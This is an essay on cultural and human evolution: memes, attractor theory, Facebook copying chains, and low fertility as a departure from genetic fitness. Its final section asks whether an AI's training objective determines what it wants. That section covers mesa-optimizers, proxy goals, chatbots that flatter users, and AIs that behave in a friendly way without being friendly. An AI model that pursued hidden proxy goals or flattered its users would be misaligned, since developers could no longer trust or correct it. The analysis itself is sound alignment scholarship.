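Dawkins's test for birds' nests is whether a change in one nest reappears in the next. Researchers can use the same test to help distinguish copying a story from reconstructing it, by changing the story and seeing whether later tellers keep the change or undo it.

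In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith studied how an invented language changed as it passed along chains of ten people. The language began with random names for 27 pictures of moving, coloured shapes. Each participant studied about half of the names and then tried to name all 27 pictures. The researchers taught these answers, including the mistakes, to the next participant. Later participants made far fewer errors, but in one chain the 27 names had shrunk to five, and people used *tuge* for everything that moved horizontally.

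The language had become easier to learn but worse for telling the pictures apart, though nobody had set out to simplify it. When the researchers removed duplicate names before teaching each new participant, the languages still became easier to learn, but this time because people began to build names from parts, such as one part for the colour and another for the movement.

A memeticist could say that the words most likely to be learnt had survived. But each participant saw only one earlier person's language, so whole languages never competed. Many changes also began as guesses about pictures whose names the participant hadn't seen. Sperber's theory explains these guesses better, while competition between words may explain which of them lasted.

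Kirby also worked with a team including Inbal Arnon and Ellen Garland to look for signs of this process in humpback whales, which learn their songs from one another. In 2025 the team reported on eight years of recordings from New Caledonia, in which a few sequences of sounds were very common and many were rare, in roughly the proportions found among words in human languages. This pattern helps people learn to pick out words, so the researchers suggested that repeated learning had produced it in both species. The evidence is indirect, because they analysed songs the whales had already learnt and didn't test whether the pattern makes songs easier for whales to learn.

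### Culture without replicators

Sperber thought that attractors usually overwhelm selection between ideas. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an ecologist, who had been building mathematical models of culture since the 1970s, didn't think cultural evolution needed replicators either. Half of the 38 models in their 1985 book allow cultural traits to vary continuously, like height. But they thought selection could still matter a great deal.

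In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) imagine people whose ideas about the Moon range from 0, a conscious being with emotions, to 1, a lifeless rock. Mixed views are possible but hard to think about. Someone who encounters a view above 0.6 therefore infers one halfway between it and 1, so 0.8 becomes 0.9 and then 0.95. Views below 0.6 move towards 0 in the same way. People are also slightly more likely, by up to 5 per cent, to learn from people with higher numbers, perhaps because they are more successful.

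After five rounds of learning, each view has moved about 97 per cent of the way to the nearer attractor. The population now behaves almost as if it contained two discrete memes, even though nobody copies anyone exactly. The weak preference for learning from some people then determines which view spreads. If 40 per cent of people start near the "rock" view, that share takes a little over 50 more rounds to reach 90 per cent.

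This is a good reply to the claim that strong attractors make selection unimportant, but it requires at least two attractors. If nearly everyone tends to give *Little Red Riding Hood* a happy ending, no other ending lasts long enough for selection to act on it.

Henrich and Boyd also show that a population can preserve an idea accurately even when individuals copy badly. This can happen when learners compare several people. Suppose that everyone in a village ties the same knot, and that a learner misreads any one demonstration 20 per cent of the time, always as the same wrong knot. If the errors are independent, a learner who watches five villagers and follows the majority will get it wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and one who watches eleven about 1 per cent. The earlier figure of 35 per cent assumes that each person learns from only one other.

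### Copying on Facebook

For a few years, Facebook left a record of who copied whom, which most culture does not. Before the site had a "Share" button, people spread messages by pasting a friend's text into their own status updates, often with changes. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) traced 4,087 such memes from April 2009 to October 2011, totaling more than 460 million copies.

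One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. People copied it without changes 89 per cent of the time, and one early version appeared more than 470,000 times. Other people rewrote it, and the new versions reached people with different politics. The researchers scored users who had stated their politics on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

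| Version: "No one should…" | Average score of those who posted it |
|---|---|
| die because they can't afford health care | −0.87 |
| die because of zombies if they can't afford a shotgun | −0.30 |
| be without a beer because they can't afford one | 0.22 |
| go broke because the government taxes and spends | 0.97 |

Adamic and colleagues found that a model without selection could account for how popular most versions became, even though the changes look like adaptation to new environments. In the model, every copy has the same chance of producing another, so an early version often becomes common because it has had longer to multiply. Most changes apparently made little difference to how well a message spread.

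Some wordings seemed to help messages spread. Messages with a line such as "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who…will" averaged about 11 copies per version, compared with 7 for versions in general. In 102 of 144 cases, the person who added this kind of line had used it in another message or had a friend who had. Bacteria similarly pick up useful genes from one another.

The study is good evidence that some cultural items replicate and that selection sometimes acts on them. It is weaker evidence about culture in general, because pasting text requires no understanding, and Sperber had explicitly set aside printing and internet forwarding. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) adds that counting changed letters, as the researchers did, ignores changes in meaning. Adding "not" to a message, for example, can reverse its meaning while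 changing only a few letters.

### What became of memetics

In the 1990s some researchers hoped that memetics, the study of memes, would become a science like genetics. Chvaja (2020), in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, reports that a search of a large database found only 41 articles from 1986 to 2004 that used the word "memetics". The *Journal of Memetics* opened in 1997 and closed about eight years later for lack of good submissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that researchers have largely abandoned the approach, though other theories have absorbed some of its insights.

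Chvaja blames the failure of memetics on the assumption, inherited from Williams and Dawkins, that evolution needs discrete units. Memeticists spent much of their effort arguing about whether memes were patterns in the brain, behaviour, or objects such as pots and books. Boyd, Richerson and their successors left that question open and tested predictions about learning, such as that people imitate those who are more successful. They also expected culture to help its carriers in many cases, whereas most memeticists emphasised the harm it could do. In 2019 the memeticist Blackmore wondered whether memetics was the same as the conventional theory of cultural evolution, and wrote that if so she might as well give up on it.

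Dawkins claimed less for memes than Dennett and Blackmore did. He wrote in 1989 that he was unsure whether culture could support Darwinian evolution, and that he had introduced memes mainly to show that genes weren't the only possible replicators. The failure of memetics therefore does little to weaken his account of genes. It counts more heavily against Dennett and Blackmore, who used memes to explain what people are.

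### Who is using whom

In the 1976 chapter, Dawkins quotes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who wrote that planting a meme in someone's mind turns the brain into "a vehicle for the meme's propagation". But Dawkins attributed the success of the idea of God to its "great psychological appeal", since it answers troubling questions and offers comfort. If people keep an idea because it comforts them, we could equally say they are using it. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White criticises the assumption that culture ultimately serves memes rather than the people who carry them.

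We can often tell whether an idea is using people as vehicles by asking what would happen if it stopped giving them what they wanted. Sperber points out that Stone Age hunters who learnt to make bows from their elders wanted to shoot well, not to copy the elders. A hunter who found a better design would presumably have switched to it. The hunters were using the idea, which spread because it was useful.

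A chain letter works differently. Adamic and colleagues found one on Facebook that said a dead girl would kill anyone who didn't pass it on. A child who copied it to stay safe was no safer for doing so, and she would probably have stopped if she had understood this. The letter exploited her fear much as a cuckoo chick exploits a warbler's response to begging calls. Dawkins's example of hellfire adds a step, because the doctrine creates the fear and then offers obedience as the remedy.

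Even a chain letter has no goal of its own, since nothing in the text steers it towards more readers. A child who copies the letter does so only as a means to her own goal of staying alive.

Ideas can also give people new goals. A priest may want to keep his vow of celibacy for its own sake, and that desire is his even if he learnt it from other priests. Even if celibacy spread because celibate priests recruited more boys, it wouldn't follow that this priest cares about recruitment. If he kept his vow in a parish where it put recruits off, that would be good evidence that he wasn't trying to spread celibacy.

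## Human goals that depart from genetic fitness

Most people who can choose the size of their family have far fewer children than they could raise. In the mid-twentieth century, Hutterite women in North America, whose church forbade contraception, averaged about ten children. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average was about 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the average at which a population replaces itself. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4.

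Fertility declined while people were becoming much richer, so poverty doesn't explain the decline. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, writes that this is perhaps as big a challenge as any for a theory of human fertility. In 1986 Daniel Vining cited the decline against biologists who expected people to use wealth to have more children. He observed that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources this way (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). In the title of his paper, he called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

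### Executing adaptations and maximising fitness

By then, researchers who applied Darwin's theory to people were dividing into two camps. Human behavioural ecologists, such as Richard Alexander and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, study whether people's choices leave them more descendants than the alternatives would, and expect behaviour to adjust to local conditions. Evolutionary psychologists, such as Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, try to identify the mental mechanisms that selection built in past environments. They see no reason to assume those mechanisms still raise fitness.

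Symons quotes a bold and a cautious version of the behavioural ecologists' position in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990). Robin Dunbar suggested that a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", could explain the variety of social behaviour within a species because it produces different behaviour in different circumstances. Alexander accepted that culture doesn't precisely follow the interests of genes, but thought that historically it had followed them "much more closely than we might have imagined".

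Symons objected that no mind could run on Dunbar's rule. Such a mind would be like a chess program that contained only the instruction "win", with nothing about which piece to move. As an alternative, Tooby and Cosmides argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that we should think of organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. If Susan salts her eggs, for example, they would ask what makes people like salt, rather than how the salt increases her fitness. They would also ask how that liking matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

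People don't pursue fitness in the way that a good chess program pursues a win. The program only executes instructions, yet it looks for a win even in positions that its programmers never saw. If people pursued fitness in the same way by executing their adaptations, they would seize new opportunities to reproduce as soon as they learnt of them. In Quillette's *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (2025), a tribute to Symons, Steven Pinker points out that contraception doesn't put people off sex and that sperm banks don't suffer from "reverse embezzlement". Exceptions are rare enough to cause a scandal, as in the case of Donald Cline, an Indiana fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm and fathered more than 90 children.

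### Why people want sugar and sex instead

Fitness is a poor target for an animal because the animal can't perceive it. A hungry woman can taste whether a fruit is sweet, but she can't tell whether eating it will give her more great-grandchildren. She will probably die before anyone can count them, and even the count would be a poor guide to her fitness because it would also depend on luck.

The concept is also very new. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness only in 1964, so nobody could have deliberately pursued it before then, though people have long known that sex leads to babies. This doesn't rule out an unconscious version of the goal, since a spider can spin a web without any concept of geometry. But an unconscious mechanism would need signals to work from, and the signals our ancestors' senses could detect were things like sweetness, warmth, a baby's cry and the respect of neighbours.

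For most of human history, sweet fruit was usually nourishing and sex often led to babies. People who simply wanted sugar and sex would have left about as many descendants as people who worked out what was best for their genes, without the effort and mistakes of that reasoning. They didn't need a strong wish for a large family, as long as they wanted sex and became attached to the babies that followed.

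Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, illustrate this with incest avoidance. People can't see which of their companions share their genes, but among our ancestors, children who grew up together from infancy were often siblings. Tooby and Cosmides propose that close contact in the first years of life reduces later sexual interest. In Israeli kibbutzim, which raised unrelated children in small groups, the sociologist Joseph Shepher found that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,000 marriages were between members of the same group. These people were avoiding suitable partners, and Tooby and Cosmides say their explanation doesn't depend on whether this helped or harmed the people's fitness.

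The kibbutz evidence is weaker than it first looks. For a 2009 study, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim. Very few described an aversion to their childhood companions, and some had felt attracted to them. Social pressure within the group may partly explain why so few people raised together married each other. Arthur Wolf's research in Taiwan provides better support. Some families there adopted a baby girl and raised her to marry their son, and these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met later.

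New environments can also reveal an appetite by separating it from the benefit it once brought. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which badly harmed their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to get enough to last about 12 hours. Heavy smokers were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons thinks that the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them, and that we can learn how those mechanisms work by studying the drugs' effects. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would instead have to look for a hidden advantage in smoking.

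### Land and wives among the Kipsigis

Some of the best evidence supporting the behavioural ecologists comes from the Kipsigis of Kenya, who farm and keep cattle, and whose men may have several wives. Borgerhoff Mulder lived among them for 18 months, learnt their language and recorded their marriages and births. Men with more land had considerably more wives, and a husband's resources strongly affected how many children each wife raised.

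To find out whether women preferred richer men, Borgerhoff Mulder reconstructed the order of marriages among a group of pioneers who settled in enemy territory between 1930 and 1949. She compared how much land each man could offer a new wife. Suppose one man has 90 acres and two wives, while another has 20 acres and no wife. If husbands divide their land equally, a woman can expect 30 acres as the first man's third wife but only 20 as the second man's only wife. The pioneers who could offer a new wife more land were more likely to attract the next bride.

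Wealth can also affect reproduction in the next generation. A comparison of several small-scale societies measured how closely people's number of surviving children followed their parents'. The coefficient averaged only 0.09 but reached 0.21 among the Kipsigis, where people whose parents had 10 per cent more surviving children than average would have about 2 per cent more themselves. Sons who inherit land can afford more wives, which probably explains some of this link.

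We would expect these results if the Kipsigis adjusted their marriages to maximise fitness, but also if women wanted only food and security for themselves and their children, because such women would prefer 30 acres to 20. Symons illustrates the general point with people who step out of the way of trucks. They presumably have more children than people who don't, but we learn almost nothing from this correlation about how they see, judge speed or move.

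A helpful trait can even correlate with lower reproduction. Symons asks us to suppose that fever helps mammals fight infection. Animals with the highest fevers might still have the fewest young, because they were the sickest to begin with. To find out whether people aim at fitness or at things that used to produce it, researchers need an environment in which those things no longer produce it.

### Small families in Albuquerque and Uppsala

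Low fertility doesn't automatically reduce fitness. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world. If a couple has eight children who can each raise only one child, they will have eight grandchildren. If they have four children and invest enough in each to let them raise three, they will have 12. A behavioural ecologist could therefore argue that modern parents have small families because this gives them more descendants later.

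Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and their colleagues tested whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren, using interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. Men from smaller families had more education and higher incomes, so parents did face a trade-off between the number of their children and the children's success. But the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

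Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that people evolved to adjust their investment in each child to the returns from skill. Among foragers, extra food or teaching eventually makes little difference to a child, and the parents do better to have another. In a modern economy, more education keeps raising a child's income, so parents keep investing in the children they already have. On this theory, a mechanism that once balanced the number of children against their prospects now leads parents to have too few for maximum fitness. In a conference version, *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan and colleagues caution that their analyses aren't a definitive test, partly because they did some of the analyses before developing the hypotheses.

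A defender of the behavioural ecologists could still say that two generations are too few, because a family with fewer grandchildren might become rich enough to have more descendants in the long run. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this by tracing the descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, using official registers up to 2009. Their sample was more representative than that of the Albuquerque study, which they criticised for recruiting whichever men were convenient.

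Having few siblings helped the Uppsala children get ahead. Children from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, and their family incomes later in life were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. They were also much more likely to go to university, and the advantage was greatest when their parents had high status. It lasted into later generations but faded. The size of the original family accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in education among the Uppsala children, 1.1 per cent among their own children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

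To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant was likely to have, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 to the total.

Children from small families had slightly lower estimated fitness than children from large families, so by this measure their parents did not gain later by having fewer children. The Uppsala children did not gain by having fewer children either. They had 1.7 on average, and their estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number they had, without levelling off even in the largest families. The correlation was 0.84.

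Goodman and colleagues conclude that low fertility helps descendants succeed socially but not biologically. Their finding is strong evidence against the idea that modern families are small because small families maximise fitness, but the data come from a peaceful, prosperous country with a generous welfare state. In 1999 James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested that high status might help a family line survive rare disasters. If each person in a poor line has three children and each person in a rich line has two, counting descent through only one parent, the poor line will have 81 members after four generations and the rich line 16. If a famine then kills nine-tenths of the poor line and a quarter of the rich one, about eight poor descendants and 12 rich ones will survive.

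Data on four generations of Swedes could not rule out this possibility. But the argument works only if disasters are frequent and severe enough, and if wealth gives enough protection. Even then, it would show only that a desire for status helped people pass on their genes in the past, not that a couple who stop at two children are protecting their genes from a future famine.

The older connection between wealth and reproduction hasn't disappeared entirely. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* found in a large American survey that men with higher incomes tended to have more children, while women with higher incomes tended to have fewer. In Uppsala, sons of high-status parents had more children than other men, mainly because men from poorer families were more often childless. These findings are fair evidence against the claim that status is now unrelated to reproduction. But rich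 men still have far fewer children than they could afford, which is hard to explain if they are maximising fitness.

### Whether fertility will rise again

Birth rates can be low even where people want children. In 2025 the United Nations Population Fund published a survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. About one in five expected to have fewer or more children than they wanted, and 39 per cent said that money had limited or would limit the size of their family. But people in many countries say that two children would be ideal, so even if everyone had the number they wanted, families would be much smaller than the Hutterites'.

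Natural selection may eventually change what people want. Suppose adults average 1.6 children, with a variance of 1.6. If we asked everyone in the next generation how many children one of their parents had, the average answer would be 1.6 + 1.6 / 1.6 = 2.6, because people with large families have more children to answer and people without children have none. If the narrow-sense heritability of family size were 0.1, selection would raise the next generation's average by a tenth of that one-child difference, from 1.6 to 1.7, provided conditions stayed the same.

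A heritability of 0.1 is realistic. In 2015 Felix Tropf and his colleagues estimated from the DNA of British and Dutch women that common genetic variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in how many children they had. In a 2023 study of nearly 790,000 people, Iain Mathieson and his colleagues found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or with childlessness. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that inherited differences in fertility would make the world's population grow larger than the United Nations expected, and that population forecasts should account for them.

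However, conditions rarely stay the same for a generation. Tropf and colleagues found in 2017 that estimates of the heritability of family size fell by up to 75 per cent when they combined people from different countries and periods. An allele that makes people have more children in one society may therefore have little effect in another, and selection can't raise fertility steadily if it keeps favouring different alleles. Changes in housing, education or religion can also affect birth rates much faster than selection can. The Amish population in North America has doubled roughly every 20 years, and a community can pass on its wish for large families through teaching.

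Even if selection raises fertility, people may not come to care about their genes. Where contraception is easy to get, an allele could spread by making people like babies more, or by making them worse at remembering to take a pill. The second change might not give them any new desire at all.

### Rebelling against genes

Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* with the sentence "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." In notes to the 1989 edition, he said that we rebel in a small way whenever we use contraception and could also rebel in a large way. Alexander hoped that, once we know what our genes have been doing, we can decide "to what extent we wish to go along". *The Evolution of Human Behavior* uses this passage as an epigraph.

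A couple who use condoms satisfy an evolved desire for sex, and may also satisfy evolved desires for rest, status or a better life for the children they already have. For Tooby and Cosmides, they are executing their adaptations in a new environment. Their behaviour hinders the spread of their genes, but it is no more a rebellion than a moth's flight into a candle, because they have received no order to reproduce that they could disobey.

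The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), which distinguishes fast, automatic mental processes from slower, deliberate reasoning. In his metaphor, genes keep automatic responses on a short leash, since each ties a particular situation to a particular behaviour. Deliberate reasoning is on a long leash because it can serve general goals and respond to circumstances that no ancestor met. A man with diabetes may want a cake as soon as he sees it and then decide not to eat it. Stanovich argued that when the two kinds of process conflict, the person's own goals should take priority over those that merely helped genes to spread in the past.

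This version of rebellion requires a person to notice a desire, judge it and act against it, so it excludes the moth and much ordinary use of contraception. But automatic responses don't always serve genes at a person's expense. A father who grabs his child out of the road without thinking is doing what he wants most. And deliberate plans can serve other people's purposes, as when someone ruins his health to get rich because his friends admire wealth. Stanovich recognised this problem and accepted that memes as well as genes could give people goals that harm them.

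Dawkins's critics can therefore ask where the rebel's own goals come from. The man with diabetes refuses the cake because he wants to live, a desire that natural selection surely helped to shape. If he refuses it because he wants to be slim, he may have learnt that desire from magazines. In *The Meme Machine*, Susan Blackmore responded to Dawkins's sentence by concluding that "there is no one to rebel", because she thought the self was a product of memes.

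Stanovich's answer draws on the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding a ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on others while they do it. Similarly, someone can judge his desire for money by how it affects his friendships, and later judge his friendships by how they have affected him. Stanovich suggested being especially suspicious of ideas that discourage people from examining them.

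This is a good reply to Blackmore, because a person can assess a desire without having any desires that arose without a cause. But it also makes the rebellion more modest, because using one desire to control another may help or harm the spread of a person's genes. If the man with diabetes lives long enough to have another child, his rebellion will have helped spread his genes.

### What each side means by a goal

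Symons quotes John and Stamati Crook's study of Tibetan families in which brothers shared a wife. The Crooks wrote that, from a Darwinian perspective, people are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". They tested this by comparing how many children people had in different kinds of marriage, and concluded that sharing a wife could raise fitness in some conditions. They did not propose a mental mechanism that would lead brothers to choose it. Here the goal is whatever outcome the behaviour would maximise if the theory were right, as in the mathematics that treats organisms as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. Behavioural ecologists can use "goal" in this way without claiming that anyone wants more descendants, but they are still predicting how many descendants people will have, and the Uppsala families did not fit that prediction.

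Evolutionary psychologists use "goal" for something in the mind. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides describe mechanisms that regulate behaviour until the world matches a state that the mind represents. Their 1992 work gives "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as examples, and says that a goal such as "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This claim seems too strong for goals that people adopt deliberately. A man could decide to have as many children as he can and plan his life around it. The claim is more convincing if it means that selection didn't give everyone this goal, since he would still have to rely on ordinary desires and knowledge to find a partner and keep the children alive.

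Dawkins's sentence about rebellion combines the two senses. The "tyranny" of the replicators refers to effects that selection has favoured, while the people who rebel have goals in the psychological sense. Combining the senses is harmless if readers can tell them apart, but writers on human evolution often make that difficult. In an obituary of the biologist Robert Trivers in Persuasion (2026), Pinker explains why parents and children can be expected to disagree about how to share resources. A mother is equally related to her son Jack and her daughter Jill, while Jack is twice as closely related to himself as to Jill. Pinker writes that the parent "tacitly wants" to give half to each, while Jack wants two-thirds for himself.

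The arithmetic describes which behaviour selection would favour, but it doesn't show that the mother or Jack has a hidden wish about genes. *Response to Buller* includes the philosopher David Buller's argument that evolutionary psychology gives no insight into latent motives, and he is right on this point. The mother may divide a cake equally because she loves both children, believes in fairness or wants them to stop shouting.

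Parents occasionally come to love a child who, because of an accident, is not genetically theirs. In 1994 a clinic in Cannes sent two newborn girls home with the wrong families. The families discovered the mistake about ten years later and met, but each decided to keep the daughter it had raised, knowing that the other girl was its genetic child. Two families are too few to show how most parents would react, and many people do care about having a child who is genetically their own.

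## Whether an AI's training objective tells us what it wants

Writers on AI risk often argue by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured fitness, yet it produced people who want sugar, friends and small families, so training an AI to score well might produce an AI that wants something other than a good score. How much the analogy can tell us depends on how closely the effects of training on an AI resemble the effects of selection on our ancestors.

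### A score outside the system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers choose a formula that scores the network's output. An algorithm called gradient descent then sets the weights by changing each one slightly in whichever direction would have improved the score, and repeating this many times.

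Suppose a network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Its developers want it to double numbers, so when the input is 1 they score it by the loss (w − 2)², where lower is better. If w starts at 0.5, the loss is 2.25 and its slope is 2 × (0.5 − 2) = −3. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from w gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. After many such steps, w is almost exactly 2 and the network doubles numbers, but it contains only the weight. The formula for the loss was in the training program, and nothing in the network calculates the loss or tries to reduce it.

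*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which an outer process shaped a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap itself isn't looking for anything. Likewise, a hare's alleles contain no formula for fitness. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal workings, and we can't settle the question by observing that its behaviour maximises something.

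If training produces an optimizer, there are two distinct objectives. Programmers write the base objective, which is the score that training uses to adjust the weights. The mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below", is whatever the finished system uses to choose between plans, and programmers do not write it.

If developers reward an AI for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red, an AI that seeks doors will earn the same reward as one that seeks red things, however long training lasts. The two behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object, where the second may go efficiently to the object instead of the door. An ethologist watching a gull sit on a dummy egg has the same difficulty telling what the gull seeks, and would also have to change the surroundings to find out.

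### The argument from human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the two objectives. They say that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive fitness. Plants only carry out responses that selection has favoured, but human brains also search for plans, so people can do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. In a footnote, they say they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof (a real case showing that something is possible).

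Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely much more on the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents it as their answer to the natural idea that developers who keep selecting friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, explains why selection gave squirrels a compulsion to hide nuts rather than a wish to pass on their genes. A squirrel with that wish would need a brain that could connect winter, food and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could have had such a brain. Mutation could produce an instinct much more easily. The supplement argues that gradient descent will also strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. It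 suggests that this has already happened with chatbots that flatter their users, because training often rewarded flattery.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares adds that a small mismatch can grow. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat fairly well, and became a serious problem only when people could make Oreos and Doritos. He and Yudkowsky expect an AI's helpfulness to fail similarly once the AI has far more options. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly pursue something that looks pointless to us, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

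The human case refutes the simple inference that if training rewards X, the trained system must want X. One counterexample is enough, even if evolution and training differ in many ways. The human case gives much weaker support to the book's forecast, which requires the two processes to be alike in the respects that determine which goals emerge. Soares made a similar distinction in an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He thought it should be uncontroversial that people trade fitness off against other things. He called it a stronger and more controversial claim that the future would not be very good if an AI valued goodness only as much as we value fitness.

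The comparison also attributes a goal to evolution, which biologists would not do. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes the squirrel that natural selection "wanted", in quotation marks, but Samir Okasha thinks that talking about selection as an agent is usually misleading. Because selection has no goals, an organism cannot fail it in the way that an AI can fail to do what its developers intended.

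Another post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, turns this into an objection. Selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and fitness measures only how strongly it favoured them. People still like sweet food, so if developers consistently select for one property, such as classifying pictures correctly, we might expect the AI to keep it. One reader agreed in a reply that calling fitness the objective was sloppy shorthand, but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy for how an AI's goals could go wrong.

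This objection shows that whether people turned out as evolution selected them to be depends on how we describe what it selected for. They did if it selected for liking sugar, but not if it selected for good nutrition. The red doors example raises the same problem, since the developers could describe their training as selection for reaching doors or for reaching red things.

### Genomes and lifetimes

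In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution is the wrong process to compare with training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and the methods that kept its goals in check stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew extremely fast once culture developed.

Evolution adjusts genomes, whereas brains do most of their learning within a lifetime. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.3 billion updates in 20 years, and then evolution makes one small change to the genome. Nearly everything individuals learn is lost when they die. Pope thinks human abilities grew so quickly because culture let people pass on some of this learning. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce an AI's behaviour, and developers don't delete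 the results of billions of learning steps before making each adjustment.

A version of Pope's essay titled *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so an ancient forager and a modern accountant are more like two separate training runs. Pope therefore denies that evolution trained people in the Pleistocene and then released them into cities, and he thinks we should compare AI training with how a person comes to value things while growing up.

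The indigobird evidence supports him, because the birds' upbringing affected which mates and nests they sought. A history of selection on genomes may therefore be a poor guide to what an animal will seek. But learning within a lifetime starts from rewards that evolution supplied. Sugar tastes good to people today, as it did to foragers, though it now does more harm. Evolution still provides an example of a reward that worked in one environment and misfired in another, and AI developers also have to choose rewards before they know every situation an AI will meet.

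In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's claim that we shouldn't cite evolution at all once we understand the mechanism behind the human case and find it absent from AI. He argues that this standard would make us give up most comparisons with past events. Pope had imagined a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. A commenter defending Pope says the example was meant to show two cases that look alike but have entirely different causes.

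Pope's argument is stronger against the prediction of a sudden jump than against the claim about goals. The prediction depended on culture escaping a limit that AI training doesn't have. But two different goals can earn the same reward in the red-door mazes whether or not anything dies at the end of training.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the processes differ, but think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. They suggest that selection made some people genuinely honest and friendly partly because so small a genome couldn't encode a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of separate habits, so it could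 produce friendly behaviour in an AI that isn't friendly.

This is an ingenious guess, but the extra room could also help developers. If training can record billions of details, many of them can be about how people want an AI to behave in particular situations. We can't tell from the size of the genome which effect is larger.

### Breeders and inspectors

Pope has another reply to the junk food example. As a summary posted with *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* explains, the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so selection could not act against wanting it. But developers can put an AI in a new situation, see what it does and penalise the behaviour they dislike. An AI also learns about human values from its training data, while no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness.

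Yudkowsky and Soares answer the second point by distinguishing understanding from caring. They argue that an AI can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. The distinction is sound. Biology students, for example, can learn Hamilton's rule without starting to want their relatives to have more children. But nobody rewards the students for wanting this, whereas developers do reward AIs for acting on human values, so the students are weak evidence about what training can achieve.

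*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals for a chosen trait than like natural selection, a comparison that takes the developers' role into account. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier suggested that if careful people kept breeding for friendliness, the process might not break down until the animals were far more capable than people are now.

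William Muir bred hens to be much less violent without finding out whether their feelings had changed. He may not have needed to know, because the hens lived in cages like the ones he had used for testing. AI developers have more reason to care about motives, since they want AIs to behave well in situations they haven't tested.

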